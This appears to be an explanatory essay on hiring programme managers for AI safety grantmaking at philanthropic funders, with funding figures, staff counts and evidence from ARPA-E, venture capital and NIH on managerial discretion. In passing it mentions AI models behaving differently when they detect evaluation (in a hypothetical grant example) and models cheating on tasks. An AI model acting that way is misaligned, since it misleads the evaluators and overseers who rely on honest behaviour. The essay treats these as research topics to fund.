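# Recruiting programme managers with alignment expertise for philanthropic funders

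## What programme managers do and who employs them

Philanthropic foundations fund much of the research on making AI systems safe, and their programme managers decide which research to fund. In November 2025 the largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had three people doing this for technical research. The team had given away $40 million in 2024 and expected to pass $130 million in 2025. It wrote in its job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, that it was triaging promising proposals aggressively because it had too few people to investigate them. It wanted staff who could judge whether a proposed experiment was feasible and new, talk knowledgeably with researchers, and see through large projects that nobody had yet defined. Few people can do all of this, and perhaps a few dozen worldwide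 do it for a living.

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and is also the name of the research field devoted to this. Technical AI safety includes alignment and other research on methods for understanding and reducing serious risks from AI systems, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (for example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), do much of this research. Nonprofits and universities do much of the rest, often with grant funding.

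A grantmaker is anyone whose job is to investigate and recommend grants. A programme manager also designs the funding programme, finds projects for it and monitors them once they are funded. Funders mostly use the title programme officer or programme director, but titles are only a loose guide to the work. Coefficient Giving's May 2026 job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks), lists four grades. A senior program associate mainly investigates funding opportunities. An associate program officer looks after part of a team's strategy, a program officer designs new grant programmes and may manage staff, and a senior program officer runs a whole area or a small team. The full programme manager role starts at about program officer, though Coefficient Giving notes that even junior people on the technical team regularly carry significant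 responsibility in areas they know well.

Passive grantmaking is evaluating the proposals that applicants send in. In active grantmaking, the programme manager decides what work is missing, finds people to do it and helps them plan it. A request for proposals (RFP), a public call that describes the work a funder wants and invites applications, combines elements of both. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description of junior grantmakers' work on that team by the fellowship programme MATS, says that drafting an RFP usually takes extensive reading and many conversations with outsiders. Handling the replies also takes time, as a single RFP might bring in 500 projects, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career review from August 2026. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice nonprofit whose main funder is Coefficient, and the review's author used to work there, so its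 enthusiasm for the job deserves some discounting, though its description of the daily work is based on interviews with people who do it.

### One grant from start to finish

Suppose two researchers at a frontier lab have built a test of whether a language model behaves better when it can tell that it is being evaluated. They want to continue the work openly at their own nonprofit, and one of them mentions this to a programme manager at a workshop. The programme manager has hoped for months that someone would take on this problem, and asks what they would do with $3 million over two years.

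The manager got into that conversation through personal contacts, and had the technical knowledge to see that the problem was open, which an outsider would have missed. After that, speed matters. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about a real case in which two people were leaving a major lab and Coefficient funded them to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them.

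The manager then investigates the proposal. The two researchers plan to compare a model's behaviour on prompts that look like evaluations with its behaviour on prompts that look like ordinary use. If the two sets also differ in another way, such as difficulty, a difference in behaviour proves little. A manager with research experience may see this on a first reading and ask for matched pairs of prompts, improving the study before anyone has spent money on it. A manager without that experience has to ask outside experts and, when they disagree, work out which of them to trust.

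The manager also has to judge the two people, and subject expertise helps less with that. Applicants have reason to present themselves well, so the manager rings people who have worked closely with them. Contacts matter again here, because the manager needs to know whom to ring and how far to trust each person's praise. Another funder has already turned the pair down. Perhaps that funder saw something wrong, or perhaps it was short of staff that month, and the manager has to find out which. Formal estimates of cost-effectiveness play a small part in these decisions. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants.

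The manager then writes up a recommendation for people who know the subject less well and have less time for it. Longview Philanthropy, a funder that advises wealthy donors, outlines the contents of this document in *Grantmaking*: the premises of the case, the best argument against the grant, numerical predictions of what it will achieve, and a plan for checking on it afterwards. Clear writing helps more here than further technical depth. A senior colleague reads the document and either approves the grant or comes back with questions. The whole process can be quick. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman found an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient approved it 12 days after the first conversation.

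Experience of funding matters most when the manager sets the terms of a grant. In the example, the manager commits the first year's money outright and promises the second year's once the pair have hired an engineer and published the matched test. A new manager might attach six conditions, or might ask in passing whether the group should also study image models and find three months later that it has started to, because applicants tend to treat a funder's passing remarks as requirements. Longview also checks an organisation's governance and legal registration before releasing money. A nonprofit that two people have only just proposed has neither, so the budget and timetable must allow for setting it up.

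After that, the manager keeps in touch with the grantee, and calls can be as frequent as every other week or as rare as once a year. When the money is about to run out, the funder decides whether to renew the grant, which Longview Philanthropy treats as a new investigation. The manager again needs technical knowledge to interpret the results and tell a sound negative finding from a badly run study. Candour matters as much. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours several stories of grantees who were shocked to lose their funding because earlier warnings had been too gentle to register.

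Programme managers spend only part of their week on grants. They also write strategy papers, look for board members and co-founders for grantees, and advise researchers who are choosing between jobs.

### The employers in late 2026

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest employer. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In early September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone. 80,000 Hours gives a higher 2025 figure of over $400 million, which Coefficient supplied privately; the two figures probably use different definitions of AI safety. By either figure, AI took more than a third of the budget, which *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) puts at just over $1 billion for all causes.

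Four teams at Coefficient make AI grants. The technical team, whose programme officers include Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau, gave more than $150 million in 2025, according to MATS. Luke Muehlhauser's governance and policy team gave over $140 million. Claire Zabel's team funds projects that matter most if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, and a capacity-building team pays for training and recruitment into the field. Individual grants have grown. Mendel and a colleague, Matt MacDermott, recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

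A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This gives grantmakers a good deal of trust, but they work within limits that the donors set. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which has previously stopped funding some of the areas in which Coefficient's staff were making grants.

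Donors are more directly involved in each decision at Longview Philanthropy. At least two staff members must find a grant exceptional before Longview recommends it, and the philanthropists it advises then decide whether to fund it. 80,000 Hours says donors in this position usually know less about the field than the grantmaker does and care more about whether a project excites them, so the grantmaker has to persuade as well as inform them in the write-up. Longview moved more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and a good deal more in the first half of 2026. It also runs a private fund, described in Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, and its own staff have the final say over those grants. That fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview's fund for the general public is closing. More than 2,000 donors gave to it, and it has granted a little over $3.5 million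 since 2022, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. That total is smaller than many single grants elsewhere in the field.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, is the newest employer and on paper by far the richest. It held assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, mostly its stake in the company, and gave about $41 million that year, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on a tax filing that the New York Times had obtained. In the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million. Much of that is for medicine, jobs and community programmes. The part closest to alignment is AI resilience. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* puts the first grants in that area at more than $130 million, which covers biosecurity,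 cybersecurity and children's use of AI as well as model safety.

The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* advertises for a "founding grantmaker" with at least three years in AI safety. The person hired will investigate grants for independent testing, alignment, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and related research, and make recommendations to the board. All but one of the board's members also vote on the board of OpenAI, the company, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). That makes the foundation's board an awkward final judge, since most of the people deciding whether to fund outside tests of frontier models also govern a firm that makes them. The foundation says it operates independently of the company. A candidate would do well to ask how often the board has rejected a recommendation, and why.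 In June 2026 the foundation still had no executive director, and in August it was recruiting for more than 20 posts.

Several smaller funders employ a handful of people each. Schmidt Sciences, the research foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025, mainly to academics, and had about two people working on it. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and invests in companies, gave roughly $30 million and planned on $100 million for 2026. Astralis Foundation is newer and smaller, and its staff moves show how few people work in this field. Julian Hazell, its head of AI strategy, came from Coefficient, and Lowe Lundin, who used to lead its AI grantmaking, has left to run another fund.

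Lundin's fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which for years was where individuals with small projects usually applied first. That fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million from 2017 on, relying largely on managers who spent most of their time on other work in the field. The managers decided in August 2026 to shut it down, and their lead explained in *Closing the LTFF* that they had other things to do that seemed more valuable. The new fund has full-time staff, about $1 million to start with and a plan to keep most grants below $150,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. It is hiring an associate programme officer.

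### The ARPA model

Much of the evidence on hiring people for such posts comes from US government agencies that follow the model of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Department of Defense founded in 1958 and later renamed DARPA. An agency of this kind hires an expert from a university, a company or elsewhere in government for three to five years, and gives that person a budget and wide authority over it. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works at ARPA-E, the energy agency. A new programme director spends up to 18 months of a three-year contract talking to researchers and choosing a technical challenge, then pitches it to the agency's leaders. If they accept, the director may have $30 million to divide among ten teams, need not follow reviewers' scores in choosing them, and can later change a team's milestones and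 budget or push to end its project. A philanthropic programme officer usually holds a permanent post and needs approval for each grant, whereas an ARPA manager gets approval once for a whole programme. The officer also has less control after the money has gone out, because many grants support an organisation in general and have no technical milestones. But the officer can fund a new institute, a training course or a single researcher without having to fit them all to one measurable technical target.

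## How few candidates there are and what an empty post costs

Julian Hazell estimated in March 2026, just after leaving Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in neighbouring jobs raised it to 70 to 90. A count from staff lists gives about 75, which is within that wider range. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (1 November 2026) counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI teams and ten people in Longview Philanthropy's AI programme. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people who work on AI resilience, including its head of biosecurity. The rest work at smaller funders, with a handful at each. Far fewer specialise in technical research; only three of Coefficient's grantmakers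 did in late 2025.

Manifund's estimates for the separate funders add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, counting some money twice where one funder gives through another. The 2026 total is about $25 million for each of the 75 people, but the work is not spread evenly. Coefficient Giving puts its technical team's final total for 2025 at $157 million in more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024. The team had three investigators, and fewer for part of the year, so each handled on average over $50 million and more than one new grant a week. Hazell compared old versions of Coefficient's staff list and found that its programme staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 in the three years to the end of 2025. The technical team's giving more than tripled in the last of those years alone.

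More than half of the 2026 total is Coefficient Giving's round figure of $1 billion, and sources disagree about what it covers. In May 2026 Coefficient announced that it was allocating around $1 billion for the year across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks. The same month, its head of AI governance, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that it expected to move about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone, and more from other donors. Manifund describes the money as being for catastrophic risks but lists it in a table of AI safety funding. Coefficient's public grants database doesn't resolve the disagreement because it omits several of the year's largest grants. The May announcement is the more careful statement, so the AI share was probably somewhat under $1 billion when Coefficient made the plan. After its heavy giving in August, AI grants may well pass $1 billion by the end of the year.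 Even if a fifth of the money went to biosecurity, Coefficient's AI grant staff would still handle almost $19 million each.

### Money from the AI companies

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. His forecast assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. 80,000 Hours cites Nan Ransohoff's forecast that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation will give $37 billion to $100 billion a year once the companies are public. Both forecasts cover giving to every cause.

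Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives the company's valuation as $1.5 trillion. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Forbes estimated earlier in the year that each founder held a little over 1.8% of the company. If that still holds, their pledges are worth about $150 billion on paper, though they are not legally binding. OpenAI's listing was still only a plan when Berger spoke in September.

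A small part of this would be enough to change the field of AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion. About 8% of Berger's $40 billion, added to what the field already gets, would give it that much every year.

The number of grantmakers that would require depends on how much money each can handle, and the table uses three rates. According to Coefficient's May announcement, each of its grantmakers is responsible for at least $10 million a year on average. Dividing its $1 billion by the 43 people on its AI teams gives $23 million. The technical team's rate in 2025 was $52 million.

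| Money moved per grantmaker per year | Grantmakers needed at $2 billion a year | Grantmakers needed at $5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 200 | 500 |
| $23 million | 86 | 215 |
| $52 million | 38 | 96 |

This year's giving is already close to $2 billion and the field has about 75 people, which puts it near the middle row of the table. At that rate, giving $5 billion a year would take about 140 more people. 80,000 Hours makes the milder claim that even doubling 2026 giving would create demand for dozens of new grantmakers, which is consistent with the table.

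The size of grants matters as much as the number of staff. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024 to bring people into AI safety, recently received $50 million from Coefficient for two years. That one grant is as much as the technical team's average investigator moved in all of 2025. A hundred people could manage $5 billion if the field comes to consist of a few dozen large organisations that need renewals, but 500 may be too few if the money is to start hundreds of new groups.

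A funder that hires for this growth also takes a risk on share prices. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the frontier labs are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He cites an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, but one person he consulted would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's established donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are also heavily exposed to AI, in which case old and new funding would shrink together. A similar loss occurred in 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended a large new source of AI safety grants, months after people had left their jobs to start projects counting on that money.

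### How recent hiring rounds ended

When Coefficient offered Jake Mendel a post on the technical team in 2024, it told him that it had no other candidate left if he refused. A year later the team wanted three or four more grantmakers. Mendel, who was by then helping to recruit them, thought it far from obvious that enough applicants would meet the hiring bar.

Applications closed on 1 December 2025, and two people whose start dates fit the round joined in January. Matt MacDermott had been a research scientist at the AI safety nonprofit LawZero (Coefficient Giving, *Matt MacDermott*). Aidan Ewart had held a research fellowship at Anthropic and was an undergraduate before that (Coefficient Giving, *Aidan Ewart*). Ben Bateman, a chief of staff with a background in nonprofit operations, followed in May (Coefficient Giving, *Ben Bateman*). But Jake Mendel is now listed under Short Timelines Special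 Projects, Claire Zabel's team (Coefficient Giving, *Jake Mendel*), so the technical team may have gained two grantmakers and lost one.

The May 2026 round was larger, with more than ten posts in five teams, though none in the technical team. Most of the posts required no deep technical expertise, but Coefficient still extended the deadline by a week because too few people had applied. The extension alone is weak evidence of a shortage, since employers extend deadlines for many reasons. Muehlhauser's remark that Coefficient routinely closes rounds with fewer hires than planned is stronger evidence, because it describes a pattern over several rounds. In July Coefficient was recruiting again, for a new team on American AI policy. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* said that successful applicants would probably allocate tens of millions of dollars a year.

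By 15 October, Coefficient's careers page listed no open posts. According to Manifund, the careers pages of Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and Astralis listed none on 1 November either, though all three accepted expressions of interest. Among the larger funders, only the OpenAI Foundation was advertising for AI safety grantmakers. It was still looking for a programme officer for AI model safety, but had taken down an advertisement for a programme director in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check software.

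This is hard to reconcile with an acute shortage. The summer's recruits may have filled the places, or the funders may prefer to approach people privately. The funders may also lack senior staff to train newcomers, which Muehlhauser says limits how many junior people his own team can take.

### Why the pool is so small

A programme manager for alignment research needs technical judgement, contacts and skill at running grants, and each requirement shrinks the pool of candidates. About 1,400 people work full time on AI safety, according to one rough extrapolation, though a Coefficient grantmaker thinks that figure is too low. Suppose that a quarter of them can judge research outside their own speciality, a quarter know enough researchers well, and a fifth would be good at running a programme. If these abilities were independent, about 17 people would have all three. If one in five of those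 were willing to change jobs, three or four would be available to hire.

These fractions are invented, and the real pool is larger than they imply because people who know the work tend to know the researchers too. Still, multiplying them shows how a field of well over a thousand people can yield a shortlist of one.

The tightest constraint may be candidates' willingness to take the job. Mendel wrote that his team looks for people who could succeed in research, and that most of them want to stay in research. Those who know the field best have settled into jobs and seldom apply. A critic of Coefficient's technical grantmaking sent it a list of about ten people he thought would do the job well. He reported that many of them did not want to give up research, though they would consider choosing grants part-time. Some candidates can also earn far more doing safety work at AI companies. Mendel also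 found that some of the strong researchers who do apply looked very good on paper but had weaknesses that ruled them out.

Funders also hire cautiously and take time to give new people full autonomy, which Hazell explained by comparing grantmaking with research. A manager can review a new researcher's paper before it is shared, but a busy manager can't quickly check a new grantmaker's judgement of a $5 million proposal without redoing much of the investigation. Hazell thinks Coefficient has probably made clear mistakes by hiring too slowly, and because it is so large, its mistakes affect the whole field. For a time, Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Coefficient who worked mainly on funding technical research, and she made her first such grants in November 2022. She left in 2025, as did two other long-serving staff who worked on AI strategy.

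Hazell and Muehlhauser partly disagree about which candidates are scarce. Hazell said that Coefficient has little trouble attracting bright young applicants but lacks people with perhaps six or more years' experience who can manage others and set a strategy. Muehlhauser replied that some posts do need years of experience, but that many generalist grantmaking posts suit people straight from a first degree or graduate school. He named four colleagues, including Hazell, whom his team had hired at that stage, and said that all four had moved large sums and helped shape the team's strategy within 18 months. Ewart's appointment suggests that the technical team is also open to people at that stage.

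The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Muehlhauser also said his team can take only a limited number of early-career people before it needs more experienced managers. If each senior person can supervise two or three newcomers, one unfilled senior post keeps out two or three juniors who would have been good enough. A funder short of both would do better to fill the senior post first.

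Another reader of the exchange observed that all four of Muehlhauser's examples had studied at Harvard or Oxford. Funders may be short of candidates partly because they search too narrowly. A critic who had run an AI policy nonprofit on grants from the field checked the public biographies of grantmaking staff at five AI safety funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He had reason to be annoyed with these funders, and online biographies are incomplete, but the finding is plausible. Science foundations and government agencies employ many people who already know how to run a programme. These people would need time to learn the subject and get to know the researchers, and no AI safety funder has published the results of hiring them.

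### Whether staff are what holds the money back

Muehlhauser wrote in May that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually stay in an account for another year. This puzzled a reader who had sometimes chosen grants part-time for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has mostly given away Tallinn's money. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF's temporary recommenders study applicants for a month or two and then send millions to organisations like these. He argued that if this works, it is easy and Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that SFF should stop if such quick judgements do harm.

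Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five, but gave four reasons why an organisation might lack money even when Coefficient thinks well of it:

- It may be looking for other donors so as to depend less on Coefficient, and money from elsewhere is harder to find.
- Its extra spending might do some good, but less per dollar than Coefficient requires.
- It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't afford to look into such claims from every grantee every few months.
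- It may be in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant, with nobody free to investigate.

He also expected his team's new recruits to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which take far longer than judging applications. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

The reply explains a good deal, but it weakens the claim that staff are the main constraint. More grantmakers would shorten the queue and allow more frequent checks, but they would not help a grantee that wants to depend less on Coefficient. Some of the money is also idle by policy, because the minimum return is a choice about when money is worth spending. As for SFF, both funders can be right, since a month of part-time study may be enough to see that METR deserves more money and still be useless for starting a new organisation.

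A different sceptic calculated that, with 1,400 people in AI safety and about 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker would be responsible for 28 people, or roughly three organisations of average size. That looks like a light load, especially since many of the 1,400 work for frontier labs or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the ratio includes only people already in the field, when much of the job is bringing in people who aren't. That is a fair answer for active grantmaking, but it doesn't address the sceptic's other point that if money is plentiful and good projects are rare, some grantmakers might be more useful running projects than looking for them.

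The technical team's growth is the best evidence that staff make a difference. Mendel reported that its headcount and its grants both roughly tripled in a year, while the spread of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If the team had already been funding everything worthwhile, the extra money would probably have gone to weaker projects. However, the team judged the quality of its own grants, and those grants were very recent. Growth in staff probably allowed the growth in grants, but it was not the only cause. In the annual letter, Berger credits other changes in 2025: a detailed request for proposals, a faster approval process, and more capable models, which made experimental safety work easier.

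Peter Favaloro, who had set up the enlarged technical team, wrote that grantmaking had suffered from a shortage of staff before the expansion, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. But when he and his colleagues tried to find out which opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

Coefficient's behaviour in late 2026 fits that observation. In September it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It has also advertised for recruiters to headhunt founders for its programme teams, and *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* predicts that finding enough qualified applicants for those jobs will be the hard part. A funder that had many fundable projects but nobody to assess them would not need to search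 for founders.

There seem to be too few grantmakers and too few founders, and both roles draw on some of the same people. Someone with wide knowledge of alignment research, many contacts and the drive to start things could run a grant programme or found an organisation that needs a grant. Hazell thinks grantmaking is underrated as a career, but that founding ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected. In these conditions, a programme manager who can turn a gap in the research into a project with someone to lead it adds more than one who only assesses applications.

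### What a year's vacancy costs

Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year and possibly more than $100 million. Leaving the post empty for a year loses less than that, because the money can still be granted later. The loss is the difference between what $30 million achieves now and what it would achieve a year later. A funder who thinks a year's delay reduces the value of safety work by a fifth would put the loss at $6 million worth of grants. A funder who expects transformative AI within two or three years would put it much higher, because some research would arrive too late to be used.

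Colleagues also take over part of the work, but they deal with the strongest applications first, so the vacancy mostly affects weaker applications and anything that takes a long time. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that might well have met its standard wait too long or be rejected outright, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly. In spring 2026 the governance team closed its request for proposals to free staff for active grantmaking, although it would have preferred to do both.

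The biggest losses from an empty post are probably projects that nobody ever proposes. Around the end of 2024, Jason Gross, a researcher, asked Mendel for $10,000 for computing time for an experiment. Mendel talked to him several times and urged him to plan something bigger. Gross's colleague Rajashree Agrawal joined the conversations, which led to a $1 million grant. Gross and Agrawal went on to found Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software does what it should. Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its start-up programme. Investors' enthusiasm is weak evidence that the work will make AI safer, but Gross and Agrawal say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. If Mendel had turned down the job a few months earlier, Coefficient would have had no other candidate to offer it to, and a colleague short of time could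 have approved the $10,000 without suggesting anything bigger.

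## How much a programme depends on its manager's judgement

Mendel pushed Gross and Agrawal towards a bigger plan partly because he liked their subject, software with mathematical proofs of correctness. He thought it could help defend against attacks and limit how much AI models cheat on their tasks. This kind of judgement is called research taste, the ability to tell which questions, methods and people are worth backing before results exist.

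A manager's judgement shapes what they ask researchers to propose, whom they pick from those who reply, and how a project changes once it is under way. DARPA is a clear example of the first. Joshua Elliott, who worked at the agency from 2017 to 2023, explains in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that candidates have to pitch their own programme at their job interview. He reckons that nine out of ten end up running a modified version or something else entirely. Elliott pitched AI for scientific modelling, but then became absorbed in why some groups of people work well together, and launched a programme that funded computer scientists and psychologists to work on his question and build AI that could coach a small team.

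He also changed projects drastically. In one programme he had spent four years and $10 million to $12 million on software that used older methods to extract causes and effects from documents. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of it with one that had some extra training, and got equal or better results at the first attempt. Smaller interventions are routine at ARPA-E, the energy agency. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), directors and research teams added or dropped milestones in at least 45% of projects. The average project gained $0.2 million and half a year, and 25 of 440 ended early.

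The best evidence is about picking, because ARPA-E keeps its outside reviewers' scores even when a director overrules them.

### Picking against the reviewers

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the ARPA-E directors' choices with the ones that reviewers' scores alone would have produced. It covers 1,216 full proposals submitted to 33 programmes between 2009 and 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. On average, three experts scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on likely impact, technical merit, team qualifications and management plan.

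Goldstein and Kearney compared each programme's selections with the same number of proposals taken from the top of its ranking by mean reviewer score. A battery programme chose nine of 74 proposals, so its cutoff was the ninth-highest score. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, worth $393 million in all, 55% had scored below the cutoff. The figure would have been zero if directors had followed the scores exactly, and about 69%, the agency's rejection rate, if they had ignored them. The directors' selections were therefore closer to what they would have been if the scores had played no part. The head of the agency makes the formal decision but nearly always accepts the director's recommendation.

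Within a programme, an extra point of mean score was still associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of selection, compared with 47 points if the agency had simply ranked proposals by score. When Goldstein and Kearney considered the most and least favourable reviews together, they found that an extra point from the most favourable reviewer was associated with a 16-point higher chance of selection, regardless of the harshest reviewer's score. An extra point from the harshest reviewer made almost no difference. A proposal that scored 5, 3 and 1 was therefore more likely to be funded than one that scored 3, 3 and 3, although their averages were the same.

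The champion's advantage is less secure than this suggests. When Goldstein and Kearney also controlled for the median score, it fell to about 6 points and was hard to distinguish from chance. When they excluded proposals with only one or two reviews, the advantage grew again, but the general preference for proposals that divided reviewers was no longer statistically significant. These results are also correlations, so a director may have followed the champion or may have seen the same merits independently.

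Scores for merit and impact predicted selection, but scores for the team's qualifications and management plan hardly did. This suggests that the directors gave more weight to the idea than to the team, at least among applicants who had submitted a full proposal. Several directors said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the comments, and some gave less weight to reviewers who worked far from the director's own field or always marked harshly. The directors also wanted several technical approaches in each programme. A reviewer who had seen only a handful of proposals couldn't know that a mediocre-looking one was the only attempt at a battery without lithium, so some of the low-scoring picks probably reflect the director's view of the whole programme more than any special insight into the proposal.

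By the end of the study, 45% of the finished projects had led to a publication, 42% to a patent application and 32% to some commercial progress, such as private investment. Projects from below the line did about as well as the others, but the estimates are rough. The low-scoring projects' publication rate was an estimated 5.5 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the true difference could be sizeable in either direction.

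Goldstein and Kearney made 15 such comparisons in their main analysis and found two exceptions. Projects that ranked low on their harshest review were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to show any output at all. One or two such results can occur by chance in 15 comparisons. But both concern the reviewers whom the directors seem to have discounted, so a manager who enjoys overruling detractors should take some notice.

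Nobody followed the high-scoring proposals that the agency rejected, so the study can't show whether the directors' portfolio beat the reviewers'. Even the oldest projects had started only six years before the data ended, and a new energy technology can take decades to matter. Even with more time, the study couldn't show whether the directors were good at finding strong proposals among the low scorers or the scores predict results so badly that a lottery would have done just as well. That would require a group of low-scoring proposals funded at random, which ARPA-E didn't have. The study is good evidence that discretion changes what gets funded and that it did no obvious early harm, but much weaker evidence that a director with excellent taste does better than an ordinary one.

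### How much managers differ

Goldstein and Kearney had too few decisions by each director to measure differences between directors. In interviews, some directors described mixing safe and risky projects, while others preferred high risk throughout. The National Academies, for whom Goldstein and Kearney had done an earlier version of the analysis, reported that the share of selected proposals with low scores ranged from about 30% to 91% across programmes. However, the average programme selected only about 11 proposals, so these shares would vary widely even if every director behaved alike.

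The Academies also found that 70% of projects changed director at least once, usually because a three-year term had run out. These projects did no worse than the others and were somewhat more likely to file for a patent. So a director's choice of topic and teams may matter more than whether the director stays, although patent applications are a coarse measure and would miss most of what a good manager does in a quarterly meeting.

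Venture capital has better data on individuals, since investors move between firms and the companies they back eventually sell for a price or fail. A partner in a venture firm chooses deals and then asks colleagues to approve them, much as a grantmaker does. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Is a VC Partnership Greater than the Sum of its Partners?*, assembled records on 5,324 investors who had sat on the boards of 11,885 young companies. They credited the partner if results stayed the same after a move, and the firm if results changed. Differences between partners explained two to five times as much of the variation in the companies' final value as differences between firms. Partners in the top quarter averaged at least $82 million per company, and those in the bottom quarter averaged less than $4 million. Even partners who invested from the same firm at the same time had consistently different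 results.

I would not carry those ratios over to philanthropy.

Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf acknowledge that partners who change firms may differ from those who stay. Half the partners had four or fewer board seats, so luck probably exaggerates the differences between them. A famous partner also hears about the best companies first, which depends on contacts as much as judgement. Venture investors eventually learn which of their investments succeeded, but a manager who funds alignment research may never learn which grants did.

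Evidence from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is less favourable to discretion. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (2020), by Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness, examines an NIH fellowship for young researchers in which staff and institute leaders could depart from the reviewers' ranking. The reviewers' scores were better than the staff's discretion at predicting who would go on to an independent research career. Fellowships are well suited to review because there are many applicants at the same stage to compare. An alignment funder's small grants for students and career changers are similar, so a manager has less reason to overrule a panel on them. The finding is less relevant to a grant like Theorem's, where the manager helped to create the proposal and had no ranking to depart from.

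Discretion also makes favouritism easier. *Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,488 applications to a 2017 competition in Kazakhstan. Anonymous experts scored the proposals, then panels of local science managers made the decisions. An applicant's organisational closeness to the decision-makers mattered more than the scores. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* reports that NIH institutes used their discretion to fund about 119 applications from white scientists with scores between the 35th and 59th percentiles, and none from Black scientists in that range. Black scientists submit only about 1.5% of applications, so even-handed treatment might have produced only about two such awards, and the absence of any is weak evidence of bias on its own.

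The Kazakh result is the more worrying for AI safety, where grantmakers and applicants often know each other. A manager who funds a former colleague may know that the colleague's work is excellent, or may simply like the colleague, and outsiders can't tell which. ARPA-E passes a proposal to a different director when the first has a conflict of interest. That only works if a second person on the staff can judge the proposal, and a team of three may well not have one.

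### Cotra's programme and Mendel's

No alignment funder has published data like ARPA-E's. There are only a few accounts from the people involved, who have reasons to think well of their own choices.

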